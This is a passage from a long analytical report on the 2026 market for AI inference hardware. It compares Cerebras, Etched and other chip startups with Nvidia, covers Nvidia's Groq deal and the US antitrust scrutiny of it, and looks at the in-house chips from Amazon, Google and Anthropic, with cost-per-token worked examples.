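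Feldman claims to have taken business directly from Nvidia. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, he said Nvidia had not wanted to lose OpenAI's fast-inference work and "we took that from them". But OpenAI uses both suppliers. Activant describes two tiers, with Codex-Spark, a coding model for quick and simple tasks, on Cerebras's machines and the more capable Codex 5.3 on GPUs. Fast inference therefore looks more like one tier of the market than the direction of the whole market, although that tier was growing. By June Cerebras was also running GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's main models, for OpenAI's engineers and selected customers.

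Price weakens the comparison with dial-up. Broadband replaced dial-up once most households could afford it, but fast tokens still cost more than slow ones, and speed matters little for jobs that run overnight. When an analyst asked how much of the market would pay the premium, Feldman gave no figure and said it would become clear over time. If the premium lasts, Cerebras can earn well from part of the market. Fast inference would take over the whole market only if the premium became very small, and Cerebras would then have to compete on cost as well.

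### Etched's case for cost and efficiency

Etched concentrates on tokens per joule and hardware cost. Hamid expects the economics of inference to depend increasingly on how many tokens a system produces per dollar and per watt. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes how the company aims to raise the whole throughput-interactivity curve, for both prefill and decode, using low-voltage circuits for throughput and memory shared between chips for speed. The paper argues that chips with only SRAM, the approach Cerebras is known for, sacrifice throughput.

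The two strategies threaten different parts of Nvidia's business, and Nvidia has much more to lose if Etched succeeds. Cerebras can leave cheap, slow inference to GPUs and still do well. It can also sell decode machines to companies that own GPUs. Feldman described that opportunity in June, and it is now the aim of the December agreement with Nvidia. Etched wants the high-volume work too, where customers compare suppliers on cost per token. It doesn't need customers to keep paying extra for speed, but it has to beat GPUs at work where large batches already make them efficient.

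### Buyers who want another supplier

According to Raghuram and Wang, the large cloud companies' in-house chips leave part of the market open to other chipmakers. A customer can rent Google's chip, the TPU, but can't buy one and install it in its own data centre. Other chipmakers can therefore sell to AI labs that have no chip designers, companies that sell inference, government AI programmes and large enterprises.

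Some of these buyers have appeared. Marlowe, founded in May, raised $277 million to build data centres around chips from Etched and AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marlowe raises a $277M seed to run AI on chips*). Cerebras has signed Amazon's cloud division AWS, Oracle and Microsoft, but Wheatley (2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*) notes concerns that these deals are small, since Cerebras's backlog rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion. That figure probably excludes Microsoft's order, because the companies signed it after the quarter had ended, about a month before the November results.

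Feldman told analysts in November that long waits and higher prices for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras's hardware. Customers who buy from Cerebras because GPUs are late may return to Nvidia when the delays end. The large cloud companies may also start selling their own chips. On the June call, an analyst mentioned press reports that Amazon might be trying to sell hardware based on its Trainium chip.

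### The other chip startups of 2026

Investors have backed the general idea as well as these two companies. The Information's *Optical Networking Startup Taps Into Investors' Chip Envy* described a "hot chip summer" in which money also went to component suppliers such as Ayar Labs, which makes optical links between AI chips.

MatX, founded by two former members of Google's chip business, raised $500 million from investors led by Jane Street and the investment firm Situational Awareness (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia*, 2026). The largest of the other rounds was SambaNova's, which raised $1 billion at an $11 billion valuation (Deutscher, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, 2026). Fractile, in London, is betting on stacked custom memory (Stanciuc, *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and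 hits $7B valuation*, 2026). The table includes d-Matrix because of its progress in production.

| Company | Funding in 2026 | Valuation | Production status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatX | more than $500 million (February) | "several billion dollars" | raised the money to produce its hardware |
| SambaNova | $1 billion (July) | $11 billion | earlier systems already on sale |
| Fractile | $720 million (November) | $7 billion post-money | commercial deployment planned for 2027 |
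| d-Matrix | – | – | full production announced in June, with volume shipments due from the summer |

The Seoul company raised $620 million at a valuation of $2.9 billion, which brings these rounds to more than $2.8 billion, nearly three times the $1 billion that Etched raised in July and August. In November, the Dutch company Axelera was in talks to raise another $400 million, nine months after a $250 million round, according to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). Axelera makes chips for "edge" AI, which runs on or near the device that uses it, so the company competes less directly for data-centre business.

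Investors have given chip startups high valuations before their products are finished. Fractile was valued at $1.1 billion six months before the November round, according to *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch* (Hart, 2026). The company claims its hardware is up to 25 times as fast as existing hardware at a tenth of the cost, but customers cannot yet test that in commercial use. The funding rounds also represent fewer independent judgements than their number suggests, because Jane Street led both MatX's round and Etched's in August.

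Not all of these companies want to replace GPUs. Converge Digest reported that d-Matrix sells its Corsair accelerator to work alongside GPUs, which run prefill while Corsair runs decode. Corsair combines SRAM with the cheaper type of memory found in phones and laptops, so it doesn't need HBM. A customer who adds such accelerators may buy fewer GPUs for decode but still needs them for prefill, so Nvidia could keep the customer but earn less from it.

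### From demand to revenue

Growing demand helps Etched and Cerebras only if their machines deliver the promised speed and cost together on customers' own models, and if the companies can build them in volume. Etched's backers stress volume production. Sequoia gives the company's motto as "production is the product", and Raghuram and Wang warn that a great architecture and a demonstration rack are not enough. Customers also have to sign contracts, take delivery and pay. By August Etched had more than $1 billion in signed contracts, according to Hamid, and one customer with a rack in use. Cerebras is much further along. In November it forecast core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, less than half of one percent of the $251 billion market that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated for the year before.

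## The case that Nvidia keeps its lead

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is about 466 times Cerebras's core revenue of $230.9 million for its third quarter, which ended a few weeks earlier, and 510 times its GAAP revenue, which 24/7 Wall St. reported as $210.8 million. Nvidia's data-centre revenue averaged nearly $1.2 billion a day, more than Cerebras expects to take in during all of 2026. Those who expect Nvidia to stay ahead argue that the causes of this gap persist.

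### Growth, customers and margins

The revenue gap has widened over the past year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 percent, while Cerebras's core revenue rose 70 percent, according to Wheatley. A year earlier, Nvidia's was about 380 times as large. A challenger this small would normally grow faster than the leader. Cerebras's managers blame a shortage of data centres, so the slower growth may reflect what the company could install more than what customers wanted.

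secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, divides the data-centre revenue by type of customer. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while sales to the largest companies grew by about 70 percent. Raghuram and Wang expect buyers without their own chip designers to look for another supplier, and many of those buyers belong to the faster-growing group. So far they have mostly bought more from Nvidia. (Some smaller clouds rent their machines to the largest ones, so the two groups overlap in practice.)

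Nvidia expects this growth to continue. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that it expects growth of about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, which roughly matches calendar 2027. If the forecast holds, revenue for the last three quarters of the current fiscal year will total $342 billion, so growth of 75 percent would add more than $250 billion in a single year. That is about as much as Bloomberg Intelligence estimated for Cerebras's potential market in 2025. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest results were its first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company in the interim.

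Nvidia's profits give it room to respond to a cheaper rival. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so each $100 of sales cost about $25 to produce. If it halved its prices, its gross margin would still be about 50 percent. Nvidia's high margin also attracts challengers, because a company with the same production costs could charge half as much and still make money, but Nvidia could match that price. Nvidia also spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses in the quarter, about five times what Etched has raised since its founding.

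In a letter to Huang, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90 percent. The figure excludes non-GPU chips, such as Google's and Cerebras's, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing must be smaller.

### CUDA and the work of changing chips

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software that programmers use to run general calculations on its GPUs, including a compiler and libraries of finished routines. Most AI researchers depend on it without writing any CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, as a series of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, PyTorch calls a small GPU program called a kernel. Somebody has usually already written and tuned that kernel for Nvidia GPUs.

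A company that moves a model to another kind of chip has to redo much of the work beneath PyTorch:

1. Engineers need a kernel, or a compiler that can generate one, for every operation in the model. The chip's maker will have covered the common operations, but perhaps not a new form of attention.
2. They divide the weights and the KV cache among the chips and arrange the exchange of partial results.
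3. They adapt the serving software, which forms batches, finds memory for each user's cache and runs speculative decoding.
4. They test the answers again. Chips round numbers in different ways, and small differences can build up over many layers.
5. They tune the system, because a first working version usually runs well below the hardware's potential.

Some of this work has to be repeated for each new family of models. GPUs need tuning too, but far more people share the benefit. The software that nearly doubled GLM-5's speed in the tests by Shan and colleagues could help anyone who owns the same Nvidia servers.

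Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia uses CUDA to tie its software to its hardware and raise the barrier for rivals. They also quote Huang's boast from 2024 that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. This can be true where power is limited. The 10-megawatt site in the earlier example earned about $315 million a year. If its GPUs cost $300 million and last four years, free chips would save the operator $75 million a year. But if the free chips produced half as many tokens, the operator would lose about $157 million a year in sales. They would have to produce at least three-quarters as many tokens as the GPUs to be worth taking. By the same reasoning, if a rival's chips produced twice as many tokens from the same power, the operator would do better to pay for them than to take free GPUs.

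CUDA protects Nvidia less in inference than in training. Researchers who are training models constantly try new operations and want each one to work the same day. A company that serves a finished model can port it once and spread the cost over trillions of tokens. Porting is also probably getting cheaper, because it is well-specified work with clear tests, which suits coding agents. A developer who buys tokens from Cerebras's cloud doesn't have to port anything, because Cerebras has already done it. Leaving CUDA is mainly a burden for companies that run their own machines, which are the customers Etched wants.

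### A new generation every year

Etched took roughly four years to deliver its first rack. In that time, Nvidia's customers went from the Hopper generation of GPUs to Blackwell and then to Rubin. Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia would release new hardware every year instead of about every two years.

The memory-bandwidth ceiling from the first section gives a rough measure of that pace. For a 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights, a Hopper-generation H100 could give one user at most 48 tokens per second. The B200 raised the limit to 114, and a Rubin GPU should raise it to around 230, a nearly fivefold increase in about four years, or almost 50 percent a year. At that rate, a startup that takes three years to turn a design into a product would need to aim for more than three times the speed of today's GPUs to match those on sale when it finishes.

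Cerebras is less exposed to this race, at least on bandwidth. Its 2024 chip, the WSE-3, still reads its memory about 1,300 times as fast as a Rubin GPU. Etched is more exposed, because each new generation of GPUs lowers the cost per token that it has to beat.

Nvidia says that Vera Rubin, its newest platform, built around the Rubin GPU, lowers the cost of a token by up to ten times compared with Blackwell, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA reports $215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports a claim of up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the late-Blackwell GB300 rack when running a coding agent with 140,000 tokens of text. Memory bandwidth has risen only two- or threefold, so most of that gain must come from elsewhere. Part of it probably comes from the speed per user chosen for the comparison. StorageReview notes that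 Nvidia's advantage widens as each user's speed rises. Near the highest speed the older rack can reach, its throughput falls towards zero, so almost any newer machine will look many times better. A buyer who serves tokens at ordinary speed should expect a gain of much less than 30 times.

By November, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin racks to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, and it had committed $390 billion to its suppliers.

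### Racks that work as one machine

Nvidia now sells many of its GPUs in racks of 72, joined by a fast network called NVLink. According to Erdil's analysis, a faster network lets an operator usefully spread a model over more chips.

A rack of 72 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each has about 13.8 terabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for a single B200. Split across the rack, they require each GPU to read only about 7 gigabytes per step, which takes less than a millisecond at full bandwidth. More than 13 terabytes remain for users' KV caches.

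A challenger that wants this high-volume work has to match the whole rack, including its network, cooling and software. Nvidia has far more experience building these systems. Nvidia's networking revenue rose 142 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January, largely because of NVLink, according to The Energy Mag. Through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia has also begun to let large cloud companies connect their own chips to NVLink and place them in its standard racks, StorageReview writes. Nvidia can then earn something even from a customer that chooses another processor.

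### Hardware that can change jobs

GPUs remain useful when model designs change, because programmers can write new kernels for them. Since 2022, developers have moved from dense models to mixtures of experts, shrunk the KV cache and adopted number formats with fewer bits. Nvidia could add support for new formats in later chips, and owners of older GPUs could usually still run the new models in some form. A chip with fixed circuits for one design might not run them at all. Etched has reduced this risk by making its machine support models other than transformers.

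Owners can also switch GPUs between training and inference, for example by serving users during the day and training models at night. Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it* argues that none of the inference startups, including Cerebras, can really break through in training, where the largest customers buy GPUs in bulk. Suppose a specialised machine costs 40 percent less per token than a GPU when both are fully busy. If the specialised machine is busy half the time and the GPU 90 percent of the time, the GPU costs slightly less per token because its owner spreads the expense over more hours of work. If steady demand keeps both busy around the clock, the specialised machine keeps its 40 percent advantage. The value of flexibility therefore depends on how predictable a customer's traffic is, and it is probably lowest for the large AI services that buy the most hardware.

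### The Groq deal

Groq was until 2025 one of the best-known independent makers of inference chips. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had been an architect of Google's first AI chip. Groq's early processors needed nine racks to serve a 70-billion-parameter model. In September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion, and on 24 December it made an agreement with Nvidia.

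In its statement, Groq described the agreement as a non-exclusive licence for its inference technology, so it may also license the technology to others. Ross would join Nvidia, along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other employees. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running GroqCloud, its service for renting inference. CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq's assets for about $20 billion, which would have been the largest purchase in Nvidia's history.

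Nvidia's annual report gives a lower price, with $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The remaining $3 billion of the reported price may be pay that employees receive only if they stay, which accountants treat as a later expense, but this is a guess.

Nvidia valued the technology it obtained at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price left after the buyer has valued each identifiable asset. US accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business. About 85 percent of the price was for something other than the technology, presumably the engineers and what Nvidia expected to build with them.

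### The regulators' response

US companies have to report large mergers to the government in advance, and the government can try to block them. A company that licenses another's technology and hires its staff may avoid that review. On 16 January 2026, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would investigate such deals at large technology companies. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) then urged the agency and the Justice Department not to let companies avoid the usual reviews, and cited Groq as an example.

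In March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They argued that a non-exclusive licence is worth little to anyone else once the engineers who would improve the technology work for Nvidia. They also cited a federal rule under which regulators judge a transaction by its substance when companies have structured it to avoid the law.

Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a September New York Times report that the Justice Department began investigating the deal soon after its announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department wants to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied that the deal promoted innovation and benefited consumers.

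The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains why a case would be hard to win. Merger cases usually depend on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control, so the government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. The article considers a forced reversal unlikely but says investigators could seek fines. It also says Nvidia made a similar arrangement with the AI company Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people. This pattern may strengthen the government's case.

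Groq lost a potential customer as well as its founder. According to a Reuters article that Warren and Blumenthal cite, the Nvidia deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq about its chips. OpenAI later agreed to take 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, four times the 750 megawatts in its contract with Cerebras.

### Nvidia's Groq-based products

Nvidia announced its first product based on Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips called LPUs (language processing units). Nvidia (2026) said on 24 August that the rack was in full production. Groq must have done much of the design before the deal, because a new chip takes more than three months to develop.

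Like Cerebras's wafer, the LPU keeps the data it needs most often in SRAM. The table combines Nvidia's published specifications with the earlier figures for the WSE-3 and the B200. The last column is bandwidth divided by capacity.

| Hardware | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Full reads of that memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (one GPU) | 192 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 42 |
| Groq 3 LPU (one chip) | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 300,000 |
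| Groq 3 LPX (rack of 256) | 128 GB SRAM | 40,000 TB/s | about 300,000 |
| WSE-3 (one wafer) | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | about 470,000 |

An LPX rack has nearly three times the SRAM of one Cerebras wafer and about twice the bandwidth. Like other SRAM machines, it has limited capacity, and Kimi K2.6's weights would fill the SRAM of four racks. Each rack therefore also has 12 terabytes of slower memory, and Nvidia sells the LPX rack as an addition to a Vera Rubin rack. StorageReview describes the arrangement as disaggregated inference, with the LPUs handling decode, but according to Nvidia's product page, the GPUs and LPUs both help compute every layer for each token during decode. That lets the system use the GPUs' large memory and the LPUs' fast memory at the same time.

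In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the LPX produced 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, with 100,000 tokens of text. Nvidia called this four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview points out that Nvidia's result came from a private system before release, while the competing figures came from public services with paying users. The result is for one stream and includes neither throughput for many users nor cost, so it doesn't show whether the LPX or Cerebras produces fast tokens more cheaply.

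Nvidia also projects that adding LPX to Vera Rubin will raise throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times for models with a trillion parameters, and revenue per watt by up to ten times. The revenue estimate depends on a price list that runs from free tokens to "premium" tokens at $45 per million and "ultra" tokens at $150 per million. Like Feldman's argument for speed, it assumes that enough customers will pay those prices.

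Nebius, a cloud company, will be the first to offer LPX. Groq is due to be the next early customer, and plans to rent out machines that Nvidia developed from Groq's own technology. Nebius says that developers will use LPX through the same programming interface as before, "with no migration to a new stack". This helps Nvidia sell LPX, but it weakens the argument that CUDA protects Nvidia's lead, because if customers can move from a GPU to an LPU without noticing, a cloud company can move them to a Cerebras machine in the same way.

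Nvidia seems to be planning for large volumes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* reports supply-chain estimates that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, with a successor chip also due in 2027. Nvidia has not confirmed these estimates, and 6,000 racks would be a lot for a product that entered full production in late August. The same estimates put Vera Rubin racks at 12,000 in 2026, or two for each LPX rack. This ratio is broadly in line with Huang's view, reported in Barchart's *As lawmakers zero in on Nvidia Groq deal*, that Groq's chips suit about 25 percent of a data centre's workload.

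### Two readings of one deal

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said that Nvidia's Groq deal removed the last argument against its shares, according to Invezz's *Nvidia stock how Groq deal removes the last remaining bear case* (2025). On this reading, an inference specialist could threaten Nvidia only while it lacked a comparable product. Nvidia could buy what it needed for less than it now earns in a month and put it into production within eight months. Rasgon also said that the deal's structure kept up a "fiction of competition", which makes the deal good for Nvidia's shareholders but bad for its customers.

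The challengers can cite the price as evidence that GPUs are the wrong tool for fast decode. Nvidia had long presented the GPU as good enough for all AI work. It then paid $17 billion, about two and a half times Groq's latest valuation, for a chip built on the opposite principle, and it now says on its product page that older designs forced customers to choose between speed and throughput. Nvidia would have had little reason to spend that much if its upcoming GPUs had been about to match the decode speed of Groq's chip.

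Both readings can be right. The deal is strong evidence that SRAM-based decode is valuable, because Nvidia knows more than anyone about what its next GPUs will do, but it is weaker evidence that an independent company will keep that value. Cerebras's December agreement with Nvidia complicates both readings. Nvidia had LPX in production and still paired its GPUs with Cerebras's machines for decode, so it apparently doesn't expect LPX to serve every customer who wants speed. But the agreement also keeps Nvidia's GPUs in the data centre, and Nvidia can sell prefill hardware whichever decode machine the customer prefers.

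### What happened to earlier challengers

Investors have backed rivals to Nvidia since the mid-2010s. The table gives approximate figures from company announcements and press reports of the time. The buyers of Nervana and Graphcore did not disclose the prices.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Peak value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | 2014 | $25 million | $400 million (sale) | Intel bought it in 2016 and dropped its chips in 2020 |
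| Habana | 2016 | $120 million | $2 billion (sale) | Intel bought it in 2019; sales later missed Intel's target |
| Graphcore | 2016 | $700 million | $2.8 billion (2020) | SoftBank bought it in 2024 for about $600 million |
| SambaNova | 2017 | $1.1 billion by 2021 | $5 billion (2021) before this year's round | still independent |
| Groq | 2016 | $1.75 billion | $6.9 billion (2025) before the deal | licensed its technology to Nvidia and lost its founder |

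Earlier challengers with promising technology or a rich parent company drew few customers away from Nvidia. Graphcore, based in Bristol, came closest to today's challengers in ambition. It made a processor with a lot of SRAM and promised to outperform GPUs on new kinds of AI model. In 2022 it lost more than $200 million on revenue of only $2.7 million. Intel, which owned Nervana and Habana, had more money and its own factories. It abandoned Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's, then missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for Habana's Gaudi line.

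Some investors still did well. Nervana and Habana sold for about 16 times the money they had raised, though Graphcore sold for less than its investors had put in. A startup can therefore make money for its investors without taking much business from Nvidia, so a high valuation for Etched or Cerebras is poor evidence that Nvidia is losing ground.

Five companies are too few to establish much about the odds. SambaNova's outcome is still undecided, and none of the other four became a lasting independent rival. If each of the four had had a one-in-four chance, all of them would still have failed about 32 percent of the time, and with a one-in-two chance, about 6 percent of the time. Their outcomes were also linked, since Intel owned two of the companies and they all faced Nvidia in the same years. The list also omits Cerebras, which is older than most of these companies and still independent.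 The record is still evidence against the idea that a good chip and several hundred million dollars are usually enough.

The challengers reply that the earlier startups entered a different market. Most of them designed their first chips before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when chipmakers competed mainly for training business and customers changed their models constantly. Inference now offers large, steady workloads, and Warren and Blumenthal cite a forecast that it will make up more than half of all AI workloads by 2030.

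The market is also much larger now, so a challenger can survive on a share too small to change Nvidia's lead much. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2021, just after Graphcore reached its peak valuation, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion. A rival with one percent of that revenue would have earned $67 million, too little to pay for developing a new generation of chips. One percent of Nvidia's current data-centre sales is about $4.3 billion a year, more than four times what Cerebras expects to earn in 2026.

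SambaNova's history offers some support for this reply. The company started with hardware for both training and inference, then shifted towards inference in 2025 after struggling to sell training systems. Late that year, Intel discussed buying it for about $1.6 billion, less than a third of its 2021 valuation. The talks ended without a deal, and by July 2026 investors valued SambaNova at $11 billion.

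## The case that the largest buyers' own chips matter more

A third view is that specialised chips will take work from Nvidia's GPUs, but that most of it will go to chips Nvidia's largest customers design for themselves. Etched and Cerebras could then be right about the hardware and still have a small market. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI already had chip programmes in July, when Li (2026), in *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia*, reported that Anthropic might join them. The largest cloud companies alone provide 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia could lose a lot of revenue if they buy fewer GPUs.

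### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

A chip startup has to find enough customers to cover the cost of designing its chip. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on inference can spread that cost over chips it was going to need anyway. It also keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a supplier, which for Nvidia is about $30,000 on a $40,000 GPU.

Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on 500,000 GPUs at $40,000 each. It designs its own chip for $1 billion, including the software, and pays $20,000 for each one. In the first year, it replaces half its GPU purchases with its own chips. All these figures are assumptions. The $20,000 is double Nvidia's production cost because the company would order fewer chips and pay a design partner such as Broadcom. How much the company saves, if anything, depends on how many of its own chips it needs to do the work of one GPU.

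| Own chips needed per GPU | Saving per GPU replaced | GPUs replaced to recover the design cost | Net result after replacing 250,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 50,000 | $4 billion saved |
| 1.5 | $10,000 | 100,000 | $1.5 billion saved |
| 2 | nothing | never | $1 billion lost |

The chip can therefore be much slower than a GPU and still pay for itself, at least where power is plentiful. But a company that spends $500 million a year buys 12,500 GPUs, and even a chip as good as a GPU would save it only $250 million a year. It would need four years to recover the design cost, and by then Nvidia would have released several new generations.

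A large buyer can also gain from its own chip without using it much. If Nvidia cuts its price by a quarter to keep the buyer from switching, the buyer saves $5 billion on 500,000 GPUs, as much as it would save before design costs by replacing half of them. Startups would then also have to compete with cheaper GPUs.

Amazon is far past the break-even point in this example. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. At that rate, it installs 50,000 in about eight days, although the count presumably includes GPUs. Amazon (2026) reported spending $94.8 billion more on property and equipment over the past 12 months than in the 12 months before, mainly because of AI. A $1 billion chip design would be about one percent of that increase.

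### How large the programmes are

Amazon gives the most detailed figures. Its chip business passed $25 billion in annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a report from Amazon's annual cloud conference. That is about 26 times the core revenue Cerebras expects for 2026, and about 6 percent of Nvidia's latest annualised data-centre revenue. The figure overstates Amazon's AI chip business because it also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, a networking and security chip.

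Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI has committed to using 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027. Amazon says Trainium also handles most of the traffic on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the computing power of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth.

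Google describes its TPU (tensor processing unit) business in less detail. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that it had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The best-known is Anthropic, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs. Kurian also said sales of TPU systems had made a "meaningful" contribution to Google Cloud's growth. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.5 billion from a year earlier. If TPU systems provided even a tenth of that increase, they brought in almost seven times Cerebras's core revenue.

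In September Kurian claimed that Google's TPU sales were twice those of its nearest rival among the large cloud companies, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). The rival is probably Amazon.

OpenAI's plans are larger than its orders from Amazon. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2029. An OpenAI chip called Jalapeño, presumably the first from this plan, now appears in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. The scale of Microsoft's and Meta's programmes is harder to judge. Microsoft introduced an inference chip, the Maia 200, in January 2026 and claimed 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. Meta first used its MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements, not to run large language models, and it now uses Google's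 chips too.

### Anthropic and Samsung

Anthropic's plan for its own chip has advanced since the summer, but the manufacturing deal still appeared unfinished in October. On 2 July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) described the project as early-stage and said Anthropic had not committed to a design. Less than two weeks later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a report that Samsung had won the contract. That report was probably premature, since in August *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) still called Samsung only the reported manufacturer, and on 12 October *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* (Design & Reuse, 2026) said Samsung "may be on the verge" of a deal.

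According to the October report, the first run would be about 200,000 chips, with Broadcom handling the design. Each chip would perform about 4,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, use 1,300 watts and have at least 192 gigabytes of HBM. These specifications are close to those of Nvidia's B200, which will be two generations behind the GPUs Nvidia is selling when Anthropic's chip is ready. The modest specifications fit the view in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* (Liu, 2026) that Anthropic wants cheaper inference more than top performance.

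The first run would use about 260 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity in OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. Design & Reuse calls the volume low for a custom chip and suggests that Anthropic is testing whether the project is viable. In the worked example, 200,000 chips would recover the design cost even if Anthropic needed 1.5 of them to replace one GPU. Raghuram and Wang count AI labs without chip teams among the startups' natural customers, and if Anthropic goes ahead, that group will lose one of its largest members.

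### Cost per token in outside tests

Large buyers' chips have often looked better in company presentations than in use, so independent tests matter. In *AWS Challenger*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on a Trainium3 server and compared performance per dollar spent owning and running the hardware. At every speed per user, Trainium3 beat every other accelerator in the comparison except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Both Trainium3 and Google's TPU matched or beat Nvidia's GB300, the generation before Vera Rubin, on cost per token.

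This is good evidence that an in-house chip can compete on cost at ordinary speeds, the part of the market that Etched wants. It is less useful to a company renting Trainium, because the comparison uses the cost of owning the hardware, and Amazon decides how much of the saving to pass on. Amazon apparently passes on some of it, since it told investors that customers who used Trainium and Graviton saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter.

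Trainium's software remains a weakness. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, found a couple of bugs while testing it and judged it far less mature than CUDA. They also found that it was improving quickly, partly because Amazon's engineers use coding agents. Anthropic already serves its models on Trainium2 and Trainium3, which suggests that a large customer with good engineers can use Trainium despite these shortcomings.

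### Who can buy these chips

Raghuram and Wang claim that customers can rent a TPU but not buy one. That was true when Etched's founders started in 2022, but it was out of date by the time the article appeared on 23 July. On the same day, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google had begun to sell TPUs for use in customers' own buildings, though it was keeping most of them for itself.

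Kurian said in October that Google was placing TPU systems in customers' data centres, and that Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI would also offer them. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that Meta is already using TPUs to serve AI models in production. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google announced two more TPUs in November, bringing the year's total to four new systems. LeMagIT judges in *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) that the two suit private data centres better than the cloud.

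Google has also made TPUs easier for outsiders to use. Two widely used programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, previously ran on TPUs through JAX, Google's programming framework. Tom's Hardware reports that new versions run PyTorch models on TPUs mostly without rewriting the models' code.

Jassy said Amazon also intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) think Amazon can make a strong case to buyers because existing suppliers charge large markups. They quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "your margin is my opportunity."

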